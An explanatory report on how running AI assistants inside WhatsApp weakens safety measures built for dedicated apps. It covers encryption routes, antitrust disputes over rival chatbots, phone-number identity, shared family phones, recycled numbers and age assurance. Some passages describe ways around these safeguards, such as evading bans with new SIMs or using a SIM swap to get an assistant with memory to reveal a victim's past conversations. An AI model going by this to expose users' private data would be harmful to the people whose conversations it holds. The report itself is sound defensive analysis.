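# How Deployment Through Messaging Apps Changes AI Safety Assumptions

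## How an assistant reaches a messaging app and what protections it was built with

An AI assistant in a messaging app is a program that people talk to as they would to a contact. It appears in their list of chats alongside friends and relatives, so they don't have to open a separate app or website. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, is the largest setting for such assistants. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* reports that WhatsApp has 3 billion users. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, counts more than 150 million in that country alone, according to Gomes (2026), in *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*. Figures for the assistants themselves are less complete. In an October 2024 statement quoted by Gomes, Meta said that its own assistant, Meta AI, had nearly 500 million monthly users, but that number is two years old, and Meta AI also runs inside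 Instagram, Facebook and Messenger.

AI companies built most of their safety measures for their own apps, where one person signs in, the company designs the screen, and the company can read the conversation. Some of those measures work about as well over WhatsApp, but others depend on conditions that no longer hold once a messaging platform (the company that runs the messaging app) stands between the user and the assistant. Telling them apart requires knowing the path a message takes and who can read it on the way.

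### One question, three routes

Suppose someone asks an assistant on WhatsApp, "How many paracetamol tablets can I take in one day?" For most people, the answer is on the packet. A twelve-year-old needs a different answer, and someone who wrote the night before that she saw no point in going on needs a different kind of conversation.

If she sends the question to her sister, it goes from her phone to WhatsApp's servers and from there to her sister's phone. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains that all messages on such services pass through the platform, even though they seem to go straight to the other person. With end-to-end encryption, the woman's phone scrambles the text before sending it, and only her sister's phone can unscramble it, using a secret key which that phone created and stores. WhatsApp carries the scrambled text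 but doesn't have the key.

Under the formal definition of the guarantee that Knodel and colleagues give, an attacker who knows the length of a message still cannot guess any fact about its content noticeably better than by chance. WhatsApp therefore cannot learn even which letter the question begins with, or whether it contains the word "paracetamol". A filter on WhatsApp's servers that looked for words connected with overdose could not work on this message unless somebody first broke the guarantee. WhatsApp still handles the metadata, such as who wrote to whom, when, and how much.

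Now she sends the same question to Meta AI, a first-party assistant, meaning one that the messaging platform built into the app. The question goes from her phone to Meta's computers, with no second phone involved. They pass the readable text to the model, which writes an answer that appears in the chat. Meta is both the messaging platform and the model provider (the company whose AI model writes the replies), so no other company needs to see the exchange. Meta can read both the question and the answer, except in some features that use Private Processing, its system for handling WhatsApp content in sealed parts of a server that it designed so that Meta itself could not read the content.

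Meta receives more than the text of messages when someone uses WhatsApp's built-in chatbot. Duong (2026), in *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot*, compared versions of WhatsApp's privacy policy for Ireland and found that, since March 2026, using the chatbot also sends Meta troubleshooting logs and usage information. The policy already disclosed other items, such as general location.

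A third company can also offer an assistant on WhatsApp. Luzia, a personal assistant popular in Brazil, works this way. Such a company is a deployer: it offers the public an assistant that runs on some provider's model. It connects through the business API, the interface through which companies send and receive WhatsApp messages by software, and to do so it needs a WhatsApp business account tied to a Meta business account, under WhatsApp's terms. The paracetamol question then makes more hops:

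1. The woman's phone encrypts the question and sends it to WhatsApp's servers, which cannot read it in transit.
2. The business API decrypts it. Meta hosts this interface, so the decryption happens on Meta's servers, on the deployer's behalf.
3. The text may pass through a service provider, a firm that operates the connection for deployers who do not want to do it themselves. WhatsApp's *Business Terms for Service Providers* make that firm responsible for the network infrastructure and for securing the link.
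4. The deployer's server receives the question, adds its own instructions and perhaps some earlier messages, and sends the bundle to the model provider.
5. The model writes an answer, which goes back the same way.

Ordinary web encryption, the kind a bank's website uses, protects the later hops from outsiders, but the company at the end of each hop receives readable text. Up to four companies (Meta, the service provider, the deployer and the model provider) can therefore handle the question in readable form, though the woman sees only one name at the top of the chat.

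The business API also limits when an assistant may write. Each message from the user starts a new 24-hour window in which the business can reply in free text. The other message types that Gomes lists (marketing, utility and authentication) all use pre-defined templates. A deployer therefore could not have the model write its own message to ask how a user was feeling two days after she last wrote.

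The remaining route needs no business account. The user links an agent, such as the open-source program OpenClaw, to her own WhatsApp account, much as she would link a laptop. WhatsApp then treats the agent as another of her devices and lets it decrypt whatever her phone can. Meta still can't read the encrypted messages it carries, but they are readable on the computer that runs the agent, and by the model provider if the model runs on somebody else's servers. The agent may also have access to everything other people write to her, even if they haven't agreed to it, and nothing in the chat shows them that a program is reading their messages.

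### The assistant as an endpoint

End-to-end encryption protects a message between endpoints, the devices or programs that hold the readable text. In a chat between sisters, both endpoints are their phones, but in a chat with an assistant, one endpoint is a company's computer or a program that forwards what it reads to a company's computer. On all of these routes, the company reads the woman's question without anyone breaking the encryption, because she sent the question to the company.

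Users could easily miss this because both chats are in one app with one reputation for privacy. Knodel and colleagues recommend that messaging companies not claim without qualification to offer end-to-end encryption if a third party uses the content of any conversation by default. They also want AI features off until the user switches them on, and they list getting consent from a whole group among the problems that a careful design has to solve. They would allow AI to process encrypted content off the user's device only if no third party can see or use that content and it is used solely to fulfil that user's own requests. These rules are sensible for messaging companies, but they do little to constrain an agent that a user chose to link herself, since the messaging company set no default and asked for no consent.

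The same fact has an upside for safety, because most chats with an assistant can be monitored for misuse even in an encrypted messaging app. A model can answer the paracetamol question only if some machine holds the question in readable form, and whoever controls that machine can usually check it. People often say that encryption makes such monitoring impossible, which is largely right for chats between two people. On the business API, the difficulty is that several companies hold the text and each has only part of the information it would need to act.

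### What a dedicated app protects, and on what assumption

A dedicated app is one that the AI company runs itself, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its main protections are these.

| Protection | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Ties conversations, settings and limits to a sign-in | One person uses one account |
| Age signals | Turn on stricter settings for teenagers, from a stated birth date, an estimate or a document | The provider knows whether the user is an adult or a teenager |
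| Session | Starts each new conversation with little or nothing carried over | The context is bounded, and the part that matters is inside it |
| Screen | Shows warnings, helpline links and a button for reporting an answer | The provider controls what the user sees |
| Model refusals | Lead the model to decline or redirect a dangerous request | The model can see enough to judge who is asking and why |
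| Readable logs | Let software and staff look for misuse after the fact | The provider can read and keep the conversation |
| Suspension | Shuts out a user who breaks the rules | The provider can identify the user, who cannot easily come back |

In such an app, several of these protections apply to the paracetamol question. The user's account may include a birth date showing that she is fourteen. If she wrote something despairing earlier in the same conversation, the model can see it. The app can display a helpline number in a separate box, even if the model leaves it out of its reply. A classifier, a second program that sorts messages by risk, can flag the exchange for closer review.

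The protections depend on one another, and most of them depend on the account. An age signal is of little use unless it describes the person typing. Suspension requires an account to suspend. Account-level monitoring, which looks for misuse across all of an account's conversations rather than in a single message, requires logs and a reliable way to tell whose they are. If an account no longer corresponds to one person, the protections that depend on it weaken even if they haven't changed.

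None of these assumptions was ever fully true. Families share a tablet and a login, children enter a false birth year, and some assistants answer people who have not signed in. Because the protections are already imperfect in the dedicated app, the fair question is whether they work better or worse in a messaging app.

Model refusals probably carry over best to a messaging app, because they come from training and stay with the model wherever it runs. But how well they work depends on the text the model receives, and on the business API the deployer decides how much of the earlier chat to send and what instructions to put in front of it. The same model may receive the paracetamol question with or without last night's message. Protections that depend on the screen carry over badly, because WhatsApp designs the screen and a deployer's warning mostly has to be part of the message.

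The power to suspend is split among the deployer, Meta and the model provider. The deployer can stop answering a particular user. Under its *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy* (2026), Meta may limit or remove the access of a deployer that breaks its rules. The model provider often knows only the deployer as its customer, and if it cuts off the deployer, all of the deployer's users lose access too.

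A first-party assistant stands to lose the least from moving into a messaging app. Meta runs WhatsApp's accounts, designs its screen and, outside Private Processing, can read users' conversations with its assistant. In principle, it could rebuild nearly every protection in the table inside WhatsApp, though it may not do so. Safety therefore depends somewhat on who else is allowed to offer an assistant there.

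### The dispute over rival assistants on WhatsApp

Until the autumn of 2025, WhatsApp's business terms placed no limit on general-purpose assistants. People could message ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia or Poke, according to Teresa Ribera, who heads competition policy at the European Commission (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the terms to bar "AI Providers" from the business API from 15 January 2026 if AI is their main offering rather than an incidental part of another service. The terms let Meta decide which services meet that description. A shop could still use AI to answer questions about deliveries, but ChatGPT could no longer operate there. Meta told the Brazilian authority that it would let the excluded companies run an automatic reply for three months, telling users where their chatbots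 were still available.

A less noticed part of the same clause restricts the use of data. A business may hire an AI company to power its WhatsApp service, but it may not let data from the service, even in anonymous or aggregate form, be used to build or improve any AI model except one it fine-tunes for its own exclusive use. As a privacy rule, this is close to what Knodel and colleagues ask for when they say that training shared models on encrypted content is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. Read literally, though, the clause would also stop a model provider from using WhatsApp conversations to train a better misuse detector for all its customers.

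Italy's competition authority was the first to act. It had opened a case in July 2025 over Meta's decision to pre-install Meta AI in WhatsApp, and in November it widened the case to cover the new terms (Wolters Kluwer, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*). It imposed interim measures in December, so the European Commission left Italy out of its wider European case in February 2026 (*Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion*, 2026). Meta added an exception to its terms for users whose phone numbers have an Italian country code. The Commission has since extended its investigation to Italy, Bloomberg (2026) reported.

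In Brazil, Luzia and a second assistant, Zapia, complained in November 2025. CADE's investigators suspended the new terms on 12 January 2026, three days before they were due to take effect, and set a fine of 250,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. Meta went to a federal court, which froze the order but lifted the freeze on 3 March. The next day CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the suspension, finding the total exclusion of other companies' AI tools disproportionate.

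From 11 March, Meta readmitted AI providers in Brazil and the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) but charged them for each message, as it had for messages to Italian users since 16 February. Ribera said the fee was so high that it still blocked access in practice. CADE ruled in April that charging breached its order, and kept the daily fine running until Meta complied in full. Meta replied that the order had never forbidden charging and that the fee was commercially reasonable. In May, Meta offered free access in Europe for one month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

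On 9 June 2026, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore rival assistants' access to WhatsApp, free of charge and on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Türkiye's regulator had already required conditions that would not hinder rival assistants in practice or economically (Turkish Competition Authority, *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure*, 2026).

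As a result, general-purpose assistants' access to WhatsApp's business API depends on country code. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), in its version of 15 October, permits these assistants only where the law requires Meta to allow them. Those places were the thirty countries of the European Economic Area, including Italy, and Türkiye, where access was free, and Brazil, where Meta was still charging six months after CADE had ruled against it.

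The legal position could still change. Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, say the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, and no ruling had emerged by early December. The Commission published the full text of its order on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises three of Meta's arguments that the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified shutting them out, and that the fees had restored real access.

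Safety is not among those three, nor does it appear in the rest of the public argument. Meta told CADE that chatbots had put an unexpected load on its servers, that their users kept turning to Meta for support, and that they paid nothing, because replies to customers were then free on the business API. Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants* reported that Meta had also said it designed the API for companies to talk to their customers, not to distribute assistants. After the June order, Meta complained about money. ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) quotes the company calling the decision "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". That complaint has gained some force since 1 October, when Meta went back to charging all other businesses for replies that OpenAI could send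 for free. The regulators argued from competition and consumer choice.

In their public statements, Meta did not argue that it cannot vouch for the age checks or crisis responses of assistants it does not run, and its rivals did not argue that users are no safer with only one assistant to choose from. The terms the Commission restored contain no limits specific to general-purpose assistants, so those that return to WhatsApp in Europe face no new conditions on checking ages, showing warnings or taking reports.

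## A phone number as the user's identity

A rival assistant that returns to WhatsApp has no sign-in page of its own because its users have already signed in to WhatsApp. The deployer usually gets a phone number instead of an account. Protections that relied on the account now depend on what the deployer can establish about the user from that number.

To open a WhatsApp account, a person enters a phone number, and WhatsApp sends a code to it. Entering the code proves that the person could receive messages at that number at that moment, usually because they held its SIM card (the chip that connects a phone to a number), so the number is decent evidence of who registered the account. It doesn't reliably show who is typing, because WhatsApp doesn't repeat the check each time someone opens the app. The account keeps working over Wi-Fi after its owner throws the SIM away, and anyone who picks up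 the unlocked phone writes under the same number.

Accounts and people don't match one to one. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, counted 4.8 WhatsApp accounts per resident in Monaco and 1.76 in the United Arab Emirates. Almost 9% of accounts worldwide also had a linked device, such as a laptop, that a second person might use.

### What a deployer learns about the sender

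Each message comes with a few facts about the sender, according to Meta's *Business-scoped user IDs* (2026). These include a profile name chosen by the user, a username if the user has one, and often the phone number. Since April 2026, they have also included a business-scoped user ID, a long code that identifies one WhatsApp user to one business. An AI company usually has more information than this about its own app's users.

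| Fact about the user | Deployer on the business API | AI company in its own app |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Profile name | Name given at sign-up |
| Contact details | Phone number, unless a username hides it | Email address, phone number, or a Google or Apple sign-in |
| Lasting identifier | Business-scoped ID, which changes when the number changes | Account ID, which survives a new number or email address |
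| Country | Dialling code, or the first two letters of the ID | Network address, billing country |
| Age | None | Often a birth date, sometimes an estimate or a document |
| Payment | None, unless the deployer sells subscriptions itself | Card or app-store details for subscribers |
| Device and network | None | Type of device, network address, history of sign-ins |

An AI company can use the details in the last row to notice a sign-in from a new phone in another country and ask for a password. A deployer on WhatsApp has no such history, and it receives the same facts whichever member of a household wrote the message. It could send users a link to sign in on its own website, which would supply much of the information in the right-hand column, but many people chose WhatsApp to avoid creating another account.

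Meta is better placed to identify users of its own assistant. Its Accounts Center lets people manage Facebook, Instagram and other accounts together. When a user adds WhatsApp to it, other Meta companies receive the user's phone number, profile picture and any age information, according to Meta's *Adding your WhatsApp account to an Accounts Center*. Meta still has no direct evidence of who is using the phone.

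### Families that share a phone

American families sometimes lend each other a phone, but in South Asia sharing is a basic part of phone use, as *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff* (Ahmed, Haque et al., 2019) points out. People there often share their passwords too, and logging out before handing the phone to a relative can look like an accusation. The paper builds on an earlier Bangladeshi study, which found that people who shared phones still wanted privacy from one another and that the usual locks worked badly for them.

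Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy is not for me, it’s for those rich women*, studied how women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh maintain privacy on shared phones. The women locked their phones or particular apps, deleted content, used private modes, or avoided some uses of the phone altogether. Privacy is even harder to maintain for women facing domestic violence. A speaker quoted by the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian organisation, described women who were nervous about calling a helpline because the number would stay in the call log, where the next user could ring it back. A chat with an assistant reveals more than a call log because the next user can read the question itself.

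These studies are qualitative, so they show how sharing works but not how common it is, and none of them involved an AI assistant. Still, their findings make it fairly easy to see what would happen with one. Suppose Nasrin, her husband and their fifteen-year-old son Rafi share a smartphone in Dhaka. They use an assistant with a memory, meaning that the deployer's software stores short notes about the user and adds the relevant ones to the model's input with each new question.

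On Monday, Nasrin asks whether a missed period could mean she is pregnant. The software stores a note that the user may be pregnant. Nasrin then deletes the chat from her phone, as some of the women in the study did with other content, but the note remains on the deployer's server.

On Wednesday, Rafi twists his ankle and asks whether he can take ibuprofen. The software retrieves the note, and the model advises against ibuprofen, citing the pregnancy. This would be reasonable advice for a pregnant woman, but it is wrong for Rafi, and it reveals his mother's secret to him. The memory and the model both worked as their designers intended. Age settings would be unreliable too, because an age estimate based on this chat would draw on three people's messages.

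On Friday, Rafi repeatedly asks for something that breaks the deployer's rules, and the deployer suspends the number. All three of them lose the assistant. Rafi can come back with a cheap second SIM. Nasrin did nothing wrong, but the suspension affects her most because she is less likely to switch to a new number when her relatives and her bank know the family one.

A shared login in a dedicated app would cause the same problem, but the app can offer separate profiles. On WhatsApp, everyone who uses the phone shares one chat with the assistant.

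Ahmed and colleagues tested one way of separating people on a shared phone. Their photo app, Nirapod, had a single login screen and two passwords, one for photos the owner would share and one for a secret gallery. The login screen didn't reveal that the second gallery existed. In a three-week trial with 21 people in Dhaka, most used the secret gallery more than the shared one, and people said they felt confident that their private photos were safe. They also had trouble remembering two passwords and worried about typing the secret one in front of someone, though nobody did so during the trial.

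A deployer could copy the idea by letting Nasrin type a private word that opens her own notes. But on WhatsApp, the word would stay in the chat, where the next person could read it and everything that followed. A simpler fix is for the assistant not to reveal private notes in its answers. It could ask everyone who wants ibuprofen whether the person taking it might be pregnant, which would protect Nasrin without revealing what is in her notes. Storing no health notes would protect privacy even more, but the model could then miss an earlier sign of despair when someone asks about paracetamol.

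### Numbers that change hands

American carriers disconnect about 35 million phone numbers a year, roughly one for every 25 in use, and must wait at least 45 days before reassigning them. Most later go to new customers. In *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, Lee and Narayanan (2021) checked 259 numbers that T-Mobile and Verizon were offering to customers for traces of previous owners, and found that 171 were still linked to an account at one or more of six large websites, including Amazon, Facebook and PayPal. The share is high partly because they drew the numbers from blocks they had already judged likely to contain recycled ones, as the summary hosted by Princeton University shows.

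They also obtained 200 recycled numbers and monitored them for a week. Nearly 10% received sensitive calls or texts meant for someone else, and longer monitoring would probably have found more.

If an account goes unused for 45 days and then becomes active on a different phone, WhatsApp treats the number as recycled and removes the old profile photo and "About" text, but it can't remove notes stored on a deployer's server. If the deployer files those notes under the phone number, the new owner could open a chat with the same assistant and receive answers shaped by the previous owner's medical history. Filing them under the business-scoped ID may not help, because Meta says a new ID is produced when a user changes their number, which is different from a number passing to someone else. A deployer that sends template reminders to take HIV medicine could also end up sending them to the number's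 new owner.

Deployers could prevent much of this by setting old notes aside after 45 days of silence until the user confirms something only the earlier user would know. This would still miss some cases, because a person can keep using WhatsApp with a disconnected number until the new owner registers it. The gap between the two owners' use might then be only hours.

An attacker can take over a number deliberately through a SIM swap, by persuading a carrier's staff to move the victim's number to a SIM that the attacker holds. Lee and Narayanan explain that some carriers check callers' identity badly, for instance by asking for two recently dialled numbers. The attacker can then register the number on WhatsApp. This doesn't give them the victim's old encrypted chats, because WhatsApp keeps delivered messages on the phone and in backups, not on its servers. But if the victim used an assistant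 with a memory, the attacker can get at those past conversations by asking it what they talked about last month.

WhatsApp's two-step verification makes the takeover harder by adding a PIN. But there must be some way past the PIN, because WhatsApp tells new owners of recycled numbers that they may need to reset the previous owner's.

SIM swaps take effort and target particular victims, so recycled and shared numbers are a greater risk for most users. People escaping a violent partner are among the exceptions. Lee and Narayanan describe how a stalker could notice that a victim had changed her number, wait until the carrier offered the old one again, and claim it. The stalker might then be able to see whatever she had told an assistant under that number.

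### Bans that don't follow the person

When a deployer suspends someone on WhatsApp, it blocks a phone number or a business-scoped ID. If the person then moves the account to a new number with WhatsApp's own tool, Meta issues a new ID and sends the deployer a notice with both the old and new IDs, so the deployer can extend the ban to the new one. If the person instead buys another SIM and registers a new account, the deployer gets no such notice, and the person appears to be a new user.

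Ordinary account turnover makes returning users harder to identify. Gegenhuber and colleagues repeated their count over several months and found that about 4% of American accounts disappeared from WhatsApp in a typical month, compared with 2% in India and less than 1% in Belgium. If its users were typical, a deployer with 100,000 American users could expect to lose about 4,000 accounts a month for reasons unrelated to bans.

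Organised abusers seem to get numbers in bulk. Every device on WhatsApp should have its own encryption keys, but the Vienna team found one key 131,406 times, across numbers from 141 countries. A faulty unofficial version of WhatsApp could explain some of this, but for many of the repeated keys the researchers saw signs of fraud, such as romance and cryptocurrency scams. Suspending one number at a time would do little to stop an operator who has thousands more.

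### Finding every number on WhatsApp

The repeated keys came to light because Gegenhuber and colleagues had managed to list almost every account on WhatsApp. The app lets people upload their address book to see which of their contacts use it. The researchers asked the same question about numbers they had generated themselves:

1. They used the published formats of phone numbers to generate 646 billion possible mobile numbers, and cut these to 63 billion by ruling out ranges that were unlikely to be in use.
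2. They queried WhatsApp's servers directly through an unofficial program, with one university server and five sessions, at about 7,000 numbers per second in each session.
3. For each number that had an account, they collected whatever anyone could see. About 57% of accounts had a public profile picture and 29% had a public "About" text.

In September 2024, researchers told Meta that WhatsApp's limits on account lookups were weak. Between December 2024 and April 2025, they used such lookups to find 3.5 billion accounts, and WhatsApp did not block them. Meta closed two later reports, one as a duplicate and the other as "not applicable", and engaged with the researchers only at the end of August 2025, days before they planned to publish. WhatsApp now limits how many different accounts a user can look up over the lifetime of an account, and the researchers confirmed by early October 2025 that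 the fix worked.

The researchers could not read anyone's messages or write under anyone's number, so the flaw did not let a stranger into another person's chat with an assistant. But it shows that a phone number is not secret, so a clinic's assistant should not release test results to someone just because they can type in the patient's number.

A deployer's logs pose the greater danger. People can give a different email address to every service, but few have more than one or two phone numbers, so a number can connect records that have nothing else in common. In 2021, someone published data on about 500 million Facebook users, including names, phone numbers and in most cases other details such as employers or birthdays. Gegenhuber and colleagues found that 58% of those numbers were still active on WhatsApp. If a deployer's logs leaked with users' phone numbers attached, anyone with the Facebook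 data could match many of the health questions in the logs to names.

### What usernames change

WhatsApp now lets people limit who sees their phone numbers. *WhatsApp Starts Rolling Out Usernames* (Brome, 2026) reported that users could only reserve a username at the end of June 2026. By 9 November, Ubergizmo's *WhatsApp Introduces Usernames And Phone Number Privacy* (2026) described the feature as widely implemented. A setting that controls who can see a user's number was still in a test version for Android. Its default was "Nobody", although people who have already saved the number can still see it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp Set to Roll Out Usernames* (2026), restricting access to a number also stops WhatsApp from automatically sharing it with a business the user contacts for the first time.

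Every WhatsApp account still needs a phone number, even if it has a username, as Vonage's *Understanding WhatsApp Usernames and BSUIDs* explains. An attacker can therefore still swap the SIM, a carrier can still recycle the number, and Nasrin's family would still be one user.

The change is larger for the deployer. When a person with a username first writes to an assistant, the deployer receives the username and the business-scoped ID but not the phone number. It still receives the number if it has exchanged messages or calls with that number in the past 30 days or has the person in its contact book, which Meta hosts and fills automatically. It can also ask a user for their number by sending a template with a button for sharing it.

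This looks like a good tradeoff for a general-purpose assistant. The ID is enough to store preferences and suspend a user, and it stays the same when the user changes their username. Because it works for only one business, it is much less useful than a phone number to anyone who steals the logs. But two deployers can't use it to find out that they have banned the same person.

### The case for phone numbers

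Despite these faults, a phone number may still be a better identifier than the email address many dedicated apps accept. A banned user can create another free email address in a minute, but a new number usually costs money and takes some effort to get, and in many countries the buyer has to show identification. That should deter a bored teenager more than a fraud ring, but most people who break an assistant's rules are probably more like the teenager.

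Bangladesh's SIM registration rules went further than most. From December 2015, phone companies had to take every customer's fingerprints and check them against the national identity database. Ahmed, Hoque and colleagues studied the programme in 2016 for *Privacy, Security, and Surveillance in the Global South*, visiting 30 registration points in Dhaka and surveying 606 people online. A minister said the checks would let the authorities verify the "real owner" of each SIM and help the police find criminals. Much of the registration took place in groceries, pharmacies and roadside booths, where shopkeepers with a day's training earned 1.80 taka (about two US cents) per registration.

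Fingerprint registration ties a number more firmly to the person who registered it, but it doesn't show which relative is using the phone. The phone company and the state hold the registered name, and the deployer doesn't receive it. The programme therefore doesn't help a deployer protect Rafi from bad advice, but police who obtain the deployer's logs could trace a question to the registered owner of the SIM, who might be Nasrin's husband.

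Linking a question to the user's phone number can be dangerous where the government objects to the question, or to WhatsApp itself. Gegenhuber and colleagues found 2.3 million WhatsApp accounts with Chinese numbers and 1.6 million with Myanmar numbers while both countries banned the app. A username would keep the user's number out of a new deployer's logs, but WhatsApp would still have it.

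## Establishing the user's age

WhatsApp gives a deployer some information about each user, but not their age. A twelve-year-old who asks how many paracetamol tablets she can take looks the same as her mother until she writes something that reveals her age. AI companies now try to distinguish minors from adults in their own apps. OpenAI has described its system in enough detail to examine which parts would still work if the same model answered over WhatsApp.

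### Three methods of age assurance

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. The simplest is self-declaration, where the service asks for a birth date and accepts the answer. It costs almost nothing, but a child can get past it by entering an earlier birth date.

Age estimation software guesses a user's age from a photo of their face or from their behavior. The result is only a probability, so the company has to decide how sure to be before it treats someone as a child.

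A document check usually compares an official ID with the user's face. It is the hardest method to fool, but many children and some adults have no suitable ID, and someone has to handle copies of the IDs that users submit.

None of these methods shows who is holding the phone a week later. A selfie from Nasrin would clear her son Rafi as well.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT uses all three methods. New users give a birth date, and a model then estimates in the background whether the account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use it, and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the stated birth date. According to *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI's policy is to apply the under-18 settings when it isn't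 confident of someone's age or has incomplete information.

OpenAI moves accounts that seem to belong to teenagers into ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on 18 August 2026. There, the model is more cautious about graphic violence, risky viral challenges, extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Teenagers can't turn this safeguard off.

An adult whom OpenAI's age prediction system mistakes for a teenager can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. After someone verifies their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. If other people share that account, age prediction would stop for them too.

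Parents can link their account to a teenager's if the teenager agrees. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that linked parents can block ChatGPT at certain hours or switch off its voice mode, image generation or memory, but can't read the conversations. Trained reviewers look at possible cases of serious self-harm or disordered eating before OpenAI alerts a parent. The alert describes the type of concern without including the chat. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent is notified and the safety alerts stop.

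### What outside testers found

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute takes some of its money from companies whose products it rates, but says it has full editorial independence.

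*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how the institute tested age prediction. Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The model acknowledged this in a reply, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

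This test doesn't measure how many real teenagers the system misses. The testers were posing as teenagers, and OpenAI's model may have detected adult patterns in how they used the accounts, or it may need more than a week to estimate a user's age. Still, the system is supposed to choose teen settings when a user's age is uncertain, and it should have treated the age of a user who kept saying she was 13 as at least uncertain.

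Results were mixed even on accounts in the teen version. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and encouraged teenagers more often than before to talk to a trusted adult. But among replies that clinical reviewers thought should include a crisis resource, the share that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

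Alerts to parents were also unreliable. On newly linked accounts, testers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert. They received four alerts in all, each for an account with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but the testers had also seen alerts fail well after those first hours.

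### The same signals in a messaging app

ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, prompts and classifiers that OpenAI turns on for certain accounts in its own app. A deployer that rents the same model for use on WhatsApp gets whatever caution the model learned in training, but it has to build the rest itself, with these signals:

| Signal in ChatGPT | Deployer on WhatsApp | Deployer on Messenger | Phone line |
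|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birth date | Has to ask in the chat | Has to ask, although Meta has the date from the Facebook account | Has to ask aloud |
| Age of the account | Only the time since the first message to this deployer | Same as WhatsApp | Only the time since the first call from this number |
| Time of day | Yes, if it guesses the time zone from the country code | Yes, if it knows the time zone | Yes, with the same guess as WhatsApp |
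| Topics | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the audio or a transcript |
| Pattern of use | One chat, which a family may share | One chat | Separate calls, perhaps from several phones |
| Selfie or ID | Link to an outside page | Link to an outside page | Link by text message, if the caller has a smartphone |
| Linked parent | Only if the deployer builds its own system | Same as WhatsApp | Same as WhatsApp |

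A phone line also provides the caller's voice, which software can use to estimate age.

Topics carry over best, but Fowler's testers supplied that signal for a week without effect. The long account history carries over badly, and it may matter most for alerts, since all four alerts came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A deployer could build up a similar history under each user's business-scoped ID, but it would then be storing a detailed record of children's worries.

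A simple partial fix is for the deployer to instruct the model to follow its rules for teenagers as soon as a user mentions being under 18, without waiting for another system to reclassify the account. This would have covered the testers who said they were 13, but it wouldn't help children who never mention their age.

### What fewer signals cost

In a hypothetical example, an assistant has 10,000 users, 10% of whom are minors. In the company's own app, its age classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. On WhatsApp, where the classifier has fewer signals, it catches 60% of the minors and wrongly flags 15% of the adults.

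| | Own app | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Minors missed | 100 | 400 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 450 | 1,350 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 31% |

Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate among adults produces many false flags. If *p* is the share of users who are minors, *c* the share of minors caught and *f* the share of adults wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). That share rises with the proportion of minors. On a homework helper where half the users are minors, 80% of the weaker classifier's flags would be correct, but it would still miss 40% of the minors.

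The deployer can catch more minors by flagging people on weaker evidence, but this also flags more adults. Those adults then have to prove their age or put up with the teen version. On WhatsApp, they would have to follow a link in a chat and upload a passport, which a scammer would also ask them to do.

For many questions, giving every user the careful reply is better than using a classifier to estimate age. An assistant can tell everyone that the paracetamol limit depends on age and weight, and where to get help after taking too much. Adults lose very little from this, but they would lose more if the assistant treated every question about sex or violence as though a child had asked it. Some topics therefore still need an estimate of age.

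### WhatsApp's age rules and Meta AI

WhatsApp's minimum age is 13, or higher where a country requires it, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The minimum was 16 in Europe and the UK until WhatsApp lowered it, as The Independent reported in *WhatsApp update makes major changes to its terms and conditions*. The Australian regulator's guide to *Meta AI* also gives 13 as the minimum age for the assistant, including inside WhatsApp and Messenger.

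Younger children can now use WhatsApp through parent-controlled accounts, which the company announced in March (WhatsApp, 2026). The parent sets up the account with both phones side by side, then decides who may contact the child and which groups the child may join. A PIN on the child's phone protects the settings. The parent can't read the child's messages, which remain end-to-end encrypted.

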